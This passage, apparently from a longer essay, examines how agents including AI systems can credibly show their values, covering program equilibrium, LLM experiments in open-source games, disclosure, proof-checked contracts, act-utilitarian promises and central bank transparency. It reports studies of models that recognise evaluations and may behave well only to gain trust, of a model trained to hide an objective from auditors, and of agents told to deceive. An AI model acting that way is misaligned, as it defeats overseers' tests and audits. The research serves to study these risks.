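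Counterparties must also be able to check an agent's history. Quakers made this fairly easy. From 1737, the children of members in Britain counted as members themselves, and a member who moved could bring his new congregation a certificate of good standing from his old one. People who had never met him could then rely on what his old congregation knew about him. Leskelä describes a similar chain among AI systems, in which A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they share a history, so A and C can reach an agreement through B.

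A shared upbringing can also help two people who each need to know what the other thinks of them. Two Quaker merchants meeting for the first time would each know how the other had grown up, and could assume the other knew the same about him. Ruth and Sam had no such shared background when Ruth wrongly thought Sam took her for a selfish player.

Finally, a track record is good evidence of values only if nobody staged it to make an impression. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, staged part of his. Soviet intelligence recruited him in 1934, a few years before he joined the British service. To hide his communist past, he joined a society that promoted friendship with Nazi Germany, and then reported on the Spanish Civil War from Franco's side, which gave him a medal. His superiors also trusted his background. Valentine Vivian, a senior officer in the service,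 later recalled vouching for Philby because he knew his family. Philby rose to run the section that worked against the Soviet Union, and fled to Moscow in 1963.

Philby's family and education were genuine, but they did not produce the loyalty his superiors expected. His years among the far right would have been good evidence against communist sympathies if he had not spent them there to hide his own. Counterparties can put more trust in events that happened before an agent had anything to gain by them, provided nobody else arranged those events on its behalf.

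## Programs and AI systems whose workings can be inspected

Philby's superiors could not look inside his head, so they had to infer his loyalty from his past. Anyone who has a computer program's source code can read the rule it follows. If people let programs act for them and show each other the code beforehand, they can check each other's decision rules directly instead of relying on signs of them. Most advanced AI systems have no readable code that spells out their decision rules, but the simpler case shows what inspection can achieve.

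### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the basic idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Suppose Ruth and Sam are selfish and play their game only once. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. This time, each submits a program that receives the text of the other's program and then chooses an action for its owner.

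Ruth's program compares the text of Sam's program with its own, then cooperates if they are identical and defects if they differ. If Sam submits the same program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If he submits anything else, Ruth's program defects and he gets at most 1. The same holds for Ruth, so neither can gain by switching to another program. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

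When Ruth and Sam were conditional cooperators, they failed to cooperate because Ruth misjudged what Sam thought of her. Her program doesn't have to judge this because it checks only the text of Sam's program, which determines how his program will respond to hers. But Ruth still needs a reason to expect that Sam will submit the matching program, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

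Tennenholtz's program is also brittle. An extra space or a renamed variable makes the texts differ, and both programs then defect even though they follow the same rule. Two people who wrote their programs separately would almost never cooperate.

In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described FairBot, a program that looks for a proof instead of a matching text. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, so nobody can exploit it as long as its logic is sound. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, using a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. According to this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

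Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and P is true. The formal system can reproduce this argument, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate, even if their code is quite different. However, no general method can work out what every program will do, so FairBot defects against some programs that would have cooperated because it cannot prove that they would.

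Another repair is for each program to run the other and observe the result. If both programs did only this, the simulations would never end. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed letting a program sometimes cooperate without running the other. Suppose Ruth's program does so 5% of the time, and otherwise runs Sam's program against its own text and copies the resulting move. If Sam's program works the same way, the chain of simulations stops after 20 programs on average and always ends in cooperation. If Sam submits a program that always defects, he gets 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2. Defecting only some of the time also gets him less than the 3 he would get from mutual cooperation, provided that Ruth's program cooperates without running his less than a third of the time.

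Oesterheld's program does not work in general with three or more players. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extended it to such games in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025). They showed that programs of this kind can support every outcome that Tennenholtz's can, but only if they all see the same random numbers rather than each drawing its own.

All these results assume that the program a counterparty reads is the one that acts. The research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, from the Effective Altruism Foundation, gives the example of two robots that each make their move by pressing a button. Even if each has read the other's program, neither knows without some further check that the program's output controls the other's hand, so reading it doesn't assure either robot of what the other will do.

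### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Until recently, research on program equilibrium was almost entirely theoretical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could take part. They first gave models the text of 239 human-written programs for repeated prisoner's dilemmas and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated.

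The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the program with a random string. A smaller model, Mistral Small, scored 40% on the original programs when it answered immediately and 80% when it reasoned step by step. Models made more mistakes about programs that used random numbers.

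These models are much better at predicting programs than people are at predicting strangers. If o4-mini, at 84% accuracy, erred equally often on cooperative and uncooperative programs, its odds of predicting cooperation would be about 28 times as high for a program that cooperated as for one that did not. For people who had talked to their partners, the odds were 2.19 times as high. But the programs were short, and the test covered only one kind of partner, so a program that always cooperates with a cooperator might still treat other partners badly.

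Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. Before writing a program for the next stage, each agent could read its opponent's last one.

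All three kinds of agent tended to do best against cooperative agents but exploited them only moderately. The deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents. The programs examined their opponents' text most in the first stage, then relied more on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

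The researchers also used the average scores to model which agents would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour, agents that simply maximised their own score took over. So visible programs allowed cooperation but did not guarantee it. Some of the cooperation may also have depended little on visibility, since tit for tat works in repeated games even when players cannot read each other's programs.

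The experiment also shows that a readable program may reveal little about its author. An agent that read its opponent's program learned how it played, but the opponent could replace the program at the next stage. To predict the replacement, the agent would have needed to know the opponent's goal.

### Disclosure and its limits

If an agent can prove its type, counterparties can learn from its refusal. Suppose four borrowers repay with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and lenders offer better terms to borrowers they consider more reliable. Each borrower can prove its own probability at no cost, and nobody can forge a proof. If all four stay silent, lenders treat each as having the average probability, 75%. The two most reliable borrowers can therefore get better terms by proving their probabilities. Lenders then expect 65% from those who remain, so the third borrower proves its probability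 too. The last borrower can stay silent, but lenders will infer that its probability is 60%.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unraveling. Unraveling would solve much of the problem with hidden values. Borrowers with a conscience would prove they had one, and lenders would correctly conclude that those who offered no proof did not, so imitators could not pass as honest.

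The argument requires lenders to know that borrowers can prove their types. Suppose each borrower has the necessary documents only half the time, and lenders can't tell who has them. Borrowers at 90% and 80% still disclose when they can, so the silent group consists of half of them and all the borrowers at 70% and 60%. The group's average is about 72%. Borrowers at 70% now prefer to stay silent even when they have documents, and those at 60% get better terms than they deserve. Lenders must also be suspicious enough of silence. In experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, participants often weren't suspicious enough when information was withheld.

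Unraveling can also fail because proving one thing reveals another. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) discusses two countries disputing territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if Country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 1 does not know whether Country 2's army is strong. Country 2 could admit inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which Country 1 could then attack.

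Suppose the territory is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. Country 2 has an 80% chance of winning if it is strong and a 40% chance if it is weak, so it will accept 70 if strong and 30 if weak. If Country 1 thinks there is a one in four chance that Country 2 is strong, it does best to offer 30 and risk a war. If Country 2 is strong, they fight, and on average Country 1 gets 10 and Country 2 gets 70, although splitting the territory 25 to 75 would have been better for both. Proving its strength would not help Country 2, because Country 1 would offer only 70 and could then attack the weak point that the proof revealed.

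DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device that can read the other's device before deciding what to reveal and what to do. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if Country 1's device is bound to offer 75 to a strong opponent and to leave the weak point alone. Otherwise it reveals nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against opponents trying to punish it. Earlier work by Françoise Forges, which had no such disclosure, also required that the outcome give players no reason to pose as another type.

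Conditional disclosure reduces how much a player must reveal to be credible. Country 2 reveals its strength only to the one counterparty that needs to know it, and only after that counterparty has bound itself not to misuse the information. But the devices themselves must be readable and binding. DiGiovanni and Clifton regard their result as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and state that current systems lack these abilities.

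### An AI that can only cooperate

People who cannot prove their values may be able to show that they have given up the option to cheat. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model people who choose an AI system to act for them in a prisoner's dilemma. Users can choose a system that cooperates or defects as they prefer, or a "moral AI" that can only cooperate. Partners see which system the user chose but not the user's preferences.

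With Ruth and Sam's payoffs, suppose everyone has the unrestricted AI and defects, so each person gets 1. If Ruth switches to the moral AI, a selfish partner will exploit her, and she loses 1. But a conditional cooperator will see that her AI has to cooperate and will cooperate too, so she gets 7, a gain of 6. If a share x of the population are conditional cooperators, she gains on average when 6x is greater than 1 - x, which means x is above 1/7. Without the AI, conditional cooperators can cooperate with strangers only if x is at least 1/3.

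Ruth's partner can therefore rely on the moral AI without knowing whether she is a good person or why she chose it. An imitator can choose it too, but only by giving up the chance to defect, so a selfish person has no reason to.

Ruth's partner, however, is not bound. Suppose a quarter of the population are conditional cooperators. In equilibrium, half of them use the moral AI, and their average material payoff is 0.75. The other half cooperate only with partners who use it, and get 1.25. Selfish people exploit everyone who uses it and get 1.5. Conditional cooperators therefore earn an average of 1, the same as if everyone had defected, and all the material gains go to the selfish.

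As in the earlier evolutionary models, Ao and Wu let preferences with higher material payoffs spread. The share of conditional cooperators therefore shrinks towards 1/7, where no one still wants the moral AI. A population that started with one quarter conditional cooperators would end up with fewer of them and no cooperation.

Ao and Wu also consider partners who do not always see which AI they face. The moral AI always gives up the safe payoff of 1, and it brings 7 only when the partner is a conditional cooperator who sees it. If partners see it with probability ρ and a share x of them are conditional cooperators, adopting it is worthwhile when 7ρx is greater than 1. With ρ = 0.8, x must be above about 18%, compared with 14% when partners always see the AI. At ρ = 3/7, the required share reaches 1/3, the same as without the AI, so the AI no longer makes cooperation possible with fewer conditional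 cooperators. Ao and Wu's result covers only values of ρ above 3/7.

In this version, Ruth does not know whether Sam has seen her AI, so her restriction is not common knowledge between them. The restriction can still change what Sam does if he is likely enough to see it. The model does assume more general common knowledge about what each AI is able to do.

Poor visibility helps conditional cooperators in one way, because they stop using the moral AI sooner and their share of the population stops falling at 18% instead of 14%. A restriction that fails in 10% of cases, leaving the user free to choose, has the opposite effect if partners know this. The moral AI then stays attractive until conditional cooperators' share has fallen to about 13%, because its users still get most of the benefit of commitment and can sometimes protect themselves.

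People can avoid exploitation if they are allowed to refuse a partner. In one equilibrium, everyone, including the selfish, then uses the moral AI and refuses anyone who does not. Everyone gets 3, so selfish people no longer have an advantage. Other equilibria still favour the selfish, so a right to refuse does not solve the problem by itself.

A selfish partner can exploit this AI because it cooperates with everybody. Tennenholtz's program requires its owner to cooperate only if the partner is bound in the same way, so a selfish partner cannot exploit the owner. An AI that followed this rule would have to verify its partner's restriction as well as show its own.

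### Checking each action

Most agreements are more complicated than a rule never to defect. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to enforce detailed agreements on an AI agent without anyone having to trust it. The parties write down in a formal language what must remain true while the agent works. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which is its only connection to the outside world. To take any action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

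In one example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the passport only to the consulate. The agency earns a commission from one hotel, so its agent tries to book it. The hotel is rated 5, so no valid proof exists and the booking does not go through. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases a payment of €300 without asking the family, so the contract binds the family too.

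Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds for every possible agent, including a malicious one, so the Airlock does not examine what the agent wants. The family does need to trust the proof checker, the rest of the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what the agent's tools do. Before signing, both sides can read the software and check that it is the software actually running, which partly closes the gap between the robot's program and what the robot does.

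But the contract protects the family only in ways someone thought to write down. Suppose two hotels are rated 8 and fit the budget, but the agency earns a commission from the more expensive one. The contract allows the agent to book that one. An agent that cared about the family would choose the cheaper hotel even without a clause about commissions. A verified restriction can give more certainty than evidence of a value, but a value can guide an agent in situations nobody foresaw.

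Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, makes a similar point about trade between AI agents. Suppose a seller's agent must leave the buyer 20% of a product's value, and the buyer's agent insists on 20%. The seller's agent estimates the value at 100 and asks for 80. The buyer's agent estimates it at 90 and will pay at most 72. They do not trade, even if the buyer has proof that the seller's agent followed its rule, because the proof does not establish which estimate is right. Xie concludes that verification reduces suspicion only about the statements it covers, and that no single proof can show that an agent is fully aligned with intentions its principal never expressed.

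In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents make commitments based on their values. They reason that an agent's values indicate which outcomes it cares about and which norms it will follow in a wide range of circumstances. Two agents that knew each other's values could therefore trust each other in cases their agreement did not mention, and could look for arrangements that served both. This is close to Leskelä's claim about normative features. But Edelman and colleagues do not solve the problem of imitators, because they leave open how to stop agents from falsely claiming to have principles.

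### What outsiders can learn about a trained system

Developers produce the decision rule of a modern AI system through training, which adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system behaves well enough, rather than by writing it line by line. People can have these numbers without understanding them. Lin and colleagues therefore describe such systems as opaque to other agents, and suggest that agents should act through readable programs instead.

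In 2020, Leskelä doubted that advanced AI systems would be much easier to read than human brains, noting that researchers still could not explain most of what a worm with 302 neurons does, despite years of work. AI systems might even be worse than people at showing their honesty, since people share an evolutionary history that adapted them to dealing with one another, and separately trained systems may have no such shared history. Understanding some of a system's decisions would not necessarily let a counterparty predict what it would do in a particular negotiation. Inspection could also come too late if the system had already changed something relevant in its surroundings.

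Commenters on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* were more hopeful. One objected that researchers know only the wiring of the worm's nervous system and not the strengths of its connections, so they cannot run it as they can an AI system. The same commenter thought it at least somewhat likely that examining an advanced system would be easier than hiding intentions in one. Another suggested that two AI systems could exchange copies and test them in imaginary situations, including some where the copy could betray its partner. Each system would learn what the other's copy did without having to understand how it worked.

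AI systems can provide kinds of evidence that people cannot. For example, a developer can run a system a thousand times with different temptations, which nobody could have done with the spy Kim Philby. But a counterparty usually has much less access to a system than its developer does. Each kind of evidence also supports a different conclusion.

The easiest evidence to obtain is what developers publish about the values they intend their systems to have. Ao and Wu note that OpenAI's Model Spec includes rules that neither developers nor users can override, and that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models combines fixed constraints with behaviour that customers can adjust. The content of these documents could easily become common knowledge, but it is evidence of the company's aims, not of what the system will do. Ciliberto and colleagues observe that training a system on written principles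 can make it more likely to comply but doesn't guarantee that it will. Outsiders can still compare the system's behaviour with the published statement, and a company that cares about its reputation would not want them to find a large difference.

Behavioural tests examine the system more directly. If a system keeps its word in all of 300 independent tests that closely resemble real use, a tester can be about 95% confident that it would break its word in less than 1% of such cases. This is far more assurance than someone making a small loan would need. But it is difficult to make tests resemble real use closely enough. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people. Good behaviour in a test that a system recognises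 is weaker evidence of its values, because the system may be behaving well only to gain trust.

Training records and the study of a system's internal workings, known as interpretability, may reveal what tests miss. Leskelä suggested that an agent built for one negotiation could be trained in view of the other side, who would then know its history from the start. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes an experiment on how much such access helps. Researchers trained a language model to pursue an objective it would not admit to, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's numerical weights and training data all discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, did not discover it.

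This is encouraging for auditors with full access, but less so for everyone else. The teams knew there was probably something to find, and the researchers had planted a single, fairly specific objective, so failing to find a bad objective in an ordinary system would be weaker evidence that it has good values. A counterparty without access would have to rely on an auditor's word, and would need to know whether the auditor was competent and independent. Leskelä considered a version of this in which several AI systems jointly build a much more capable one to judge their honesty, but thought running it might cost more than the agreements were worth.

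Evidence about a trained system applies to every identical copy. A person who has never dealt with a particular AI agent can draw on what others have learned about the same model, much as Quaker merchants could draw on what people knew about other Quakers. But users can give the same model very different instructions, so a counterparty has to know an agent's instructions as well as its model. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, the cooperative agents and the deceptive ones all ran on Kimi K2. According to Ao and Wu, one emerging standard, the Agent2Agent Protocol, requires an agent to publish a card with its identity, provider, version and capabilities, but the card does not certify how the agent will behave.

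## When being known for a value does not help

Even if perfect inspection made an agent's values common knowledge among everyone it dealt with, a borrower whose conscience was too weak to outweigh the gain from cheating would still get no loan. A strong and admirable value can also fail to support a promise. One such value, which philosophers have studied at length, is the wish to do as much good as possible.

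### Promises among act-utilitarians

An act-utilitarian always does whatever will produce the most total welfare, counting everyone's equally. In the loan example, repaying leaves A and B with 20 between them and keeping the money leaves them with 5, so an act-utilitarian B would rather repay. But repayment is worth 30 to A, so if B meets someone to whom the money would be worth more, B will give it to that person instead. If A knows this, A will lend only if the chance of B meeting such a person is below 1/3.

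D. H. Hodgson went further in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), arguing that if everyone were an act-utilitarian and knew that the others were too, promises would lose their point, even if nobody ever misapplied the principle. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15 Singer, “Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?”* sets out his reasoning. A promise is useful because the listener expects the speaker to keep it. An act-utilitarian speaker will keep it only if that does the most good, which usually requires the listener to expect it. The listener knows this, so she will expect the speaker to keep the promise only if she thinks the speaker believes that she does. Neither has an independent reason to form these beliefs, so she doesn't expect the promise to be kept and the speaker has no reason to keep it.

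Suppose Paul promises to help Nora move house on Saturday, and it is common knowledge that both are act-utilitarians. His help is worth 8 if she relies on him, but only 2 if she makes other arrangements. On the day, he will learn of some other good he could do instead, and its value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. He comes whenever he thinks his help is worth more than the alternative, which is 80% of the time if he thinks she is relying on him and 20% if he thinks she is not. Nora relies on him only if she thinks he is more likely than not to come.

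If both expect her to rely on Paul, he will probably come, and she is right to rely on him. If both expect her to make other arrangements, he will probably stay away, and she is right to make them. Their shared values are consistent with either pattern, and Paul's promise doesn't change any of the numbers.

### Replies to Hodgson

Hodgson's argument started a long dispute, which J. L. Mackie joined with *The Disutility of Act-Utilitarianism* (1973). Peter Singer had replied to Hodgson that a statement can be false in many ways but true in only one. Someone who asks which of ten buses to catch is more likely to catch the right one if she hears the truth, even if she is only 50% likely to believe it. An objection published on MIT OpenCourseWare is that some questions have only two answers, such as whether there is a late train on Mondays. In such cases, a listener who expects a lie can learn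 as much from it as a trusting listener learns from the truth.

Singer also seems to have thought that act-utilitarians would be at least slightly more likely to tell the truth than to lie. The handout raises doubts about this assumption, but if it is true, a slight tendency can be enough to justify relying on someone. If Paul thinks there is a 51% chance that Nora is relying on him, his help is worth a little over 5 on average, so he is slightly more likely than not to come. Nora should therefore rely on him, and once he realises this, he will come 80% of the time.

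In *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972), David Lewis explained where such a tendency might come from. He argued that Hodgson had tacitly assumed that his utilitarians could reason only from the facts stated in the example, whereas real people know more. If Nora has seen people keep promises like Paul's, she has some reason to expect him, and her expectation gives him an act-utilitarian reason to come. Allan Gibbard also treated the problem as one of coordination, first in his 1971 dissertation and later in *Act-Utilitarian Agreements* (1978).

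Adrian Piper thought these replies assumed what they needed to prove. In *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, she argues that no precedent could form in a society whose only public rule was to do the most good, because the rule could require people to continue a regular practice only if they already had one. Lewis and Gibbard also give their agents a short list of options with known values, such as going to the tennis courts or staying at home, but Piper argues that the agents would face an almost unlimited number of options and have no reason to favour any of them.

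This objection has some force against a society that starts with no shared history. But a precedent is useful if it makes Nora think Paul is slightly more likely than not to come, even if it doesn't justify anything. Almost any shared history could do that.

Lewis's reply therefore probably shows that act-utilitarians could make useful agreements. It is less successful in showing that they could make commitments, because a commitment is supposed to bind people exactly when they have a reason to do something else. Even if Nora relies on him, Paul stays away on the one Saturday in five when he finds something better to do. Liberman (2020) explains that on act-consequentialist accounts of promising, people ought to keep a promise only to the extent that fulfilling the expectations it raised does more good than disappointing them.

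Singer suggested that Paul also has a reason to support the general practice of keeping promises, since everyone benefits from it. But one broken promise does very little harm to the practice, so this reason is easy to outweigh. Paul could instead train himself to keep promises without calculating each time. Hodgson replied that this would partially reject act-utilitarianism, because Paul would be forming a habit of doing things that are wrong by act-utilitarian standards. The handout compares the habit to parents' love for their children, which sometimes leads them to do less good than they could but which nobody should want to lose. Paul might well do more good with the habit than without it. In that case, Nora needs to know about the habit, and she can learn little from his belief in act-utilitarianism.

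Common knowledge that everyone is an act-utilitarian might even make promises less credible. In *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, Piper (1978) imagines a society of act-utilitarians who do not know that the others are act-utilitarians too. They keep promises and follow other ordinary rules partly because they think their neighbours believe in these rules and expect people to follow them. To one another, they look like people who believe in the rules for their own sake. If they all learned the truth, each would lose this reason for following the rules, and Piper thinks the result could well be chaos.

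### Fair people who disagree about fairness

Some values give people a reason to keep a promise but leave open what keeping it means. Suppose two partners promise to divide the profits of their shop fairly, and it is common knowledge that both care a great deal about fairness. They have invested the same amount and work the same hours, so for years an equal split is fair by any reasonable standard. Then one of them falls ill and misses half of a year in which the shop earns a profit of 60.

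The partner who was ill thinks fair partners share good and bad luck, so each should get 30. The other thinks each should be paid for the months they worked, which gives her 40 and him 20. Their claims add up to 70, but the profit is only 60. If neither gives way, they go to court and the legal fees use up the whole profit. Both are keeping their promise as they understand it, and each may suspect the other of twisting fairness to get more money.

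The partner who was ill could discourage exaggerated claims by accepting a demand for 40 only three times in four. His partner would then get 30 on average, the same as from an equal split, so she would gain nothing by exaggerating. But this would not resolve a sincere disagreement. If she believes that 40 is fair, she may ask for it anyway, and they would then lose the entire profit a quarter of the time, an average loss of 15.

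Knowing an agent's values is most useful in situations that an agreement doesn't mention, which is why Edelman and colleagues want AI agents to base commitments on values. But people have also had the least chance in these situations to find out whether they apply the same value in the same way. Macé and colleagues point out that an agent may never have thought of some ideas of fairness that others hold. The agent then can't assign a sensible probability to meeting someone who holds them. Partners who rely on a shared value would be safer if they agreed beforehand on a person to settle disputes, since both can know whom to obey without knowing what she will decide.

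### A central bank whose goals everyone knows

Public knowledge of an agent's goals can also weaken a commitment that was partly working. Central banks promise low inflation, but they have a reason to break this promise because surprise inflation temporarily raises employment. People come to expect the inflation, so on average they get higher prices and no extra jobs.

Faust and Svensson (2001), in *Transparency and Credibility*, modelled a bank whose employment goal changes over time and is hidden from the public. People estimate the goal from the inflation that the bank's policy produces. If inflation is high, they infer that the bank is aiming for high employment, and because its goal changes slowly, they also expect high inflation next year. This makes it harder for the bank to surprise them again, so it has a reason to restrain inflation now.

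If people could see a central bank's goal directly, they would learn nothing new about it from high inflation. The bank could then cause surprise inflation this year without damaging its reputation. Faust and Svensson found that making the goal observable leads to the worst equilibrium.

They reached this result by numerical calculation. Frankel and Kartik (2015), in *What Kind of Transparency?*, explain the mechanism with a model simple enough to solve by hand. A bank decides how far to loosen its policy, and inflation equals the amount of loosening minus a shock that only the bank can see. The public sees the loosening and has to guess why the bank did it. The bank may be offsetting a shock, in which case inflation will not rise, or it may want more inflation.

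Suppose each point of surprise inflation is worth 2 to the bank, and the bank loses half the square of the difference between actual inflation and the rate it prefers. If the public knows the preferred rate, it attributes any extra loosening to a shock and leaves its expectations unchanged, so each extra point of inflation is a complete surprise. The bank keeps loosening until inflation is 2 points above its preferred rate, where the loss from a little more inflation would equal the gain. But people can work this out and expect the extra 2 points, so nobody is surprised and the bank loses 2²/2 = 2.

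Now suppose the public does not know the preferred rate and thinks it varies as much as the shocks do. The public then attributes half of any extra loosening to the bank's preferences, so its expected inflation rises by half a point for each extra point of inflation. The other half is a surprise, which is worth 1 to the bank. The bank therefore stops when inflation is 1 point above its preferred rate and loses only 0.5. In general, if the shocks have variance S, the preferred rate has variance T, and a point of surprise is worth γ, inflation exceeds the preferred rate by γS/(S + T).

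Uncertainty about the bank's goals helps here only because those goals give it a reason to cheat. Frankel and Kartik note that a government could in principle appoint a banker who cares only about inflation (γ = 0). That banker would have no temptation to cheat, so secrecy would not help. Secrecy also makes inflation harder to predict. In a version of the model where the bank aims for a particular level of output, a little uncertainty about its goals helps only if its temptation to cheat is large compared with the public's uncertainty about shocks.

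The argument does not justify hiding the bank's actions. If people saw its policy less clearly, their expectations would respond less to it, and the bank would be more tempted to surprise them. Faust and Svensson likewise found that society generally benefits when the bank reveals its intentions, though the bank itself often does not benefit. In such models, it is best for people to see an agent's actions clearly but remain unsure of its goals.

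Much the same can happen with personal reputations. Suppose everyone knows that a shopkeeper is honest about large sums and careless about small ones. Short-changing a customer by a small amount would not hurt his reputation, because his customers already expect it. If they were still making up their minds about him, he would have a reason to count change carefully.

### Cooperators and colliding commitments

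Even a perfectly credible commitment can hurt the agent that makes it. Suppose Ruth and Sam play their prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no fixed end, and Sam is selfish. If he thinks Ruth will stop cooperating once he cheats her, he expects to get 3 in every round by cooperating, or 5 once and 1 in every later round by cheating, so he cooperates if he thinks the game will last long enough. But if he knows Ruth cooperates unconditionally, he can cheat in every round and get 5 each time, while she gets 0. She would have done better if he had been less sure of her, even if she had behaved the same way. The selfish people who exploited users of Ao and Wu's moral AI relied on the same kind of certainty.

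In the game of chicken, a reputation for never swerving helps against drivers who can still swerve, but not against a driver with the same reputation. If both are bound to stay on course, they will crash even if each knows everything about the other, because neither can act on what they know.

How often this happens depends on how common such drivers are. Suppose a share k of drivers are visibly committed. With the payoffs Alice had in the earlier game of chicken, committed drivers get 0 against ordinary drivers and -10 against each other, for an average of -10k. Ordinary drivers swerve when they meet a committed one and get -1. When two ordinary drivers meet, suppose they toss a coin to decide who swerves, so each gets -1/2 on average. An ordinary driver's overall average is therefore -(1 + k)/2. Commitment gives a better average only if k is below 1/19, or about one driver in twenty.

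Timing makes the problem worse when agents choose to commit. A driver who sees that the other has thrown out her steering wheel will keep his own, so each wants to be first. Macé and colleagues worry that advanced AI systems could face this pressure and commit before thinking carefully. Two such systems might each make a sensible commitment, assuming that the other had not yet made one.

A conditional commitment can avoid such crashes. A driver could be bound to stay on course unless the other driver is unable to swerve. She would then have to swerve for drivers who are committed unconditionally, but the -1 from swerving is much better than the -10 from a crash. She would also need to recognise the other driver's commitment in time.

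### Agents that reconsider

An agent can also get into trouble because others know when it will give up a commitment. Earlier, Alice played chicken against an opponent who moved first and could predict her perfectly, and she followed the policy that looked best at the start. Macé and colleagues consider a version in which Alice has never imagined a crazy opponent who dares no matter what. She plans to dare whatever happens and is certain that her opponent will foresee this and swerve. Then he dares, and it occurs to her that he may be crazy.

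A closed-minded Alice would ignore this new possibility and dare as planned. An open-minded Alice asks what probability c she should have given to a crazy opponent before the game, had she thought of it. She does not count his dare as evidence that he is crazy, because that would mean abandoning updateless choice. She then follows the policy that is best for that c, which, as before, means swerving if c is greater than 1/10. For example, if she decides that she should have considered both kinds of opponent equally likely, always daring is worth -5 to her and swerving -1, so she swerves.

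An ordinary opponent who can predict this will dare so that Alice thinks of crazy opponents and swerves. She then gets -1. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have got 0.

But a closed-minded Alice crashes whenever her opponent really is crazy. If c = 0.2, she meets a crazy opponent 20% of the time. Being open-minded loses her 1 against ordinary opponents but saves her 9 against crazy ones, so on average she gets -1 instead of -2.

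Macé and colleagues also describe a compromise, in which an agent revises its policy except where doing so would let others exploit it. In this game, this agent always dares. It avoids exploitation, but by its own revised probabilities it expects -2 when it could have had -1. They conclude that avoiding exploitation is not worth this loss, and prefer the open-minded agent. This seems right for these payoffs, but if a crash were only slightly worse than swerving, Alice would gain less by keeping an open mind.

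### Reasons to stay partly opaque

An open-minded Alice does badly against ordinary opponents because they can predict her perfectly. Suppose instead that an ordinary opponent has the same payoffs as Alice and thinks she is open-minded with probability h. Daring is worth -10(1 - h) to him, since he crashes if she is closed-minded, and swerving is worth -1. He therefore swerves if h is below 0.9, so slightly more than a one in ten chance that she is closed-minded is enough to deter him. Alice then gets 0 from ordinary opponents and -1 from crazy ones, which averages -0.2 if c = 0.2. This is better than she could do with either policy if everyone could read it.

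If opponents can tell which policy an agent has, the advantage may shift toward being closed-minded. Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent might want to make itself closed-minded if this would change how others respond, for example because they can simulate a fixed policy more easily, which makes it a more effective commitment.

Defenders have a similar reason to hide the exact limits of their patience. Suppose a defender retaliates only if a challenger takes more than a certain amount, and the challenger loses 10 if the defender retaliates. If everyone knows that the limit is 6, the challenger takes 6. If the challenger thinks the limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, taking an amount x provokes retaliation with probability x/10. The challenger's expected gain is

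x(1 - x/10) - 10(x/10) = -x²/10,

which is negative for any amount, so the challenger takes nothing.

The borrowers could get better terms by proving their reliability, but even a defender with a very low limit gains nothing by proving it, because the challenger already leaves everyone alone. Secrecy protects defenders only if the challenger believes that some limits are low. If every limit lay between 5 and 10, the challenger could safely take 5.

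An agent may also want to hide its values because they conflict with other people's. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that a utilitarian living among people with ordinary morals might sometimes do the most good by secretly breaking a useful rule. He added that the view that such secrecy is useful should itself be kept secret.

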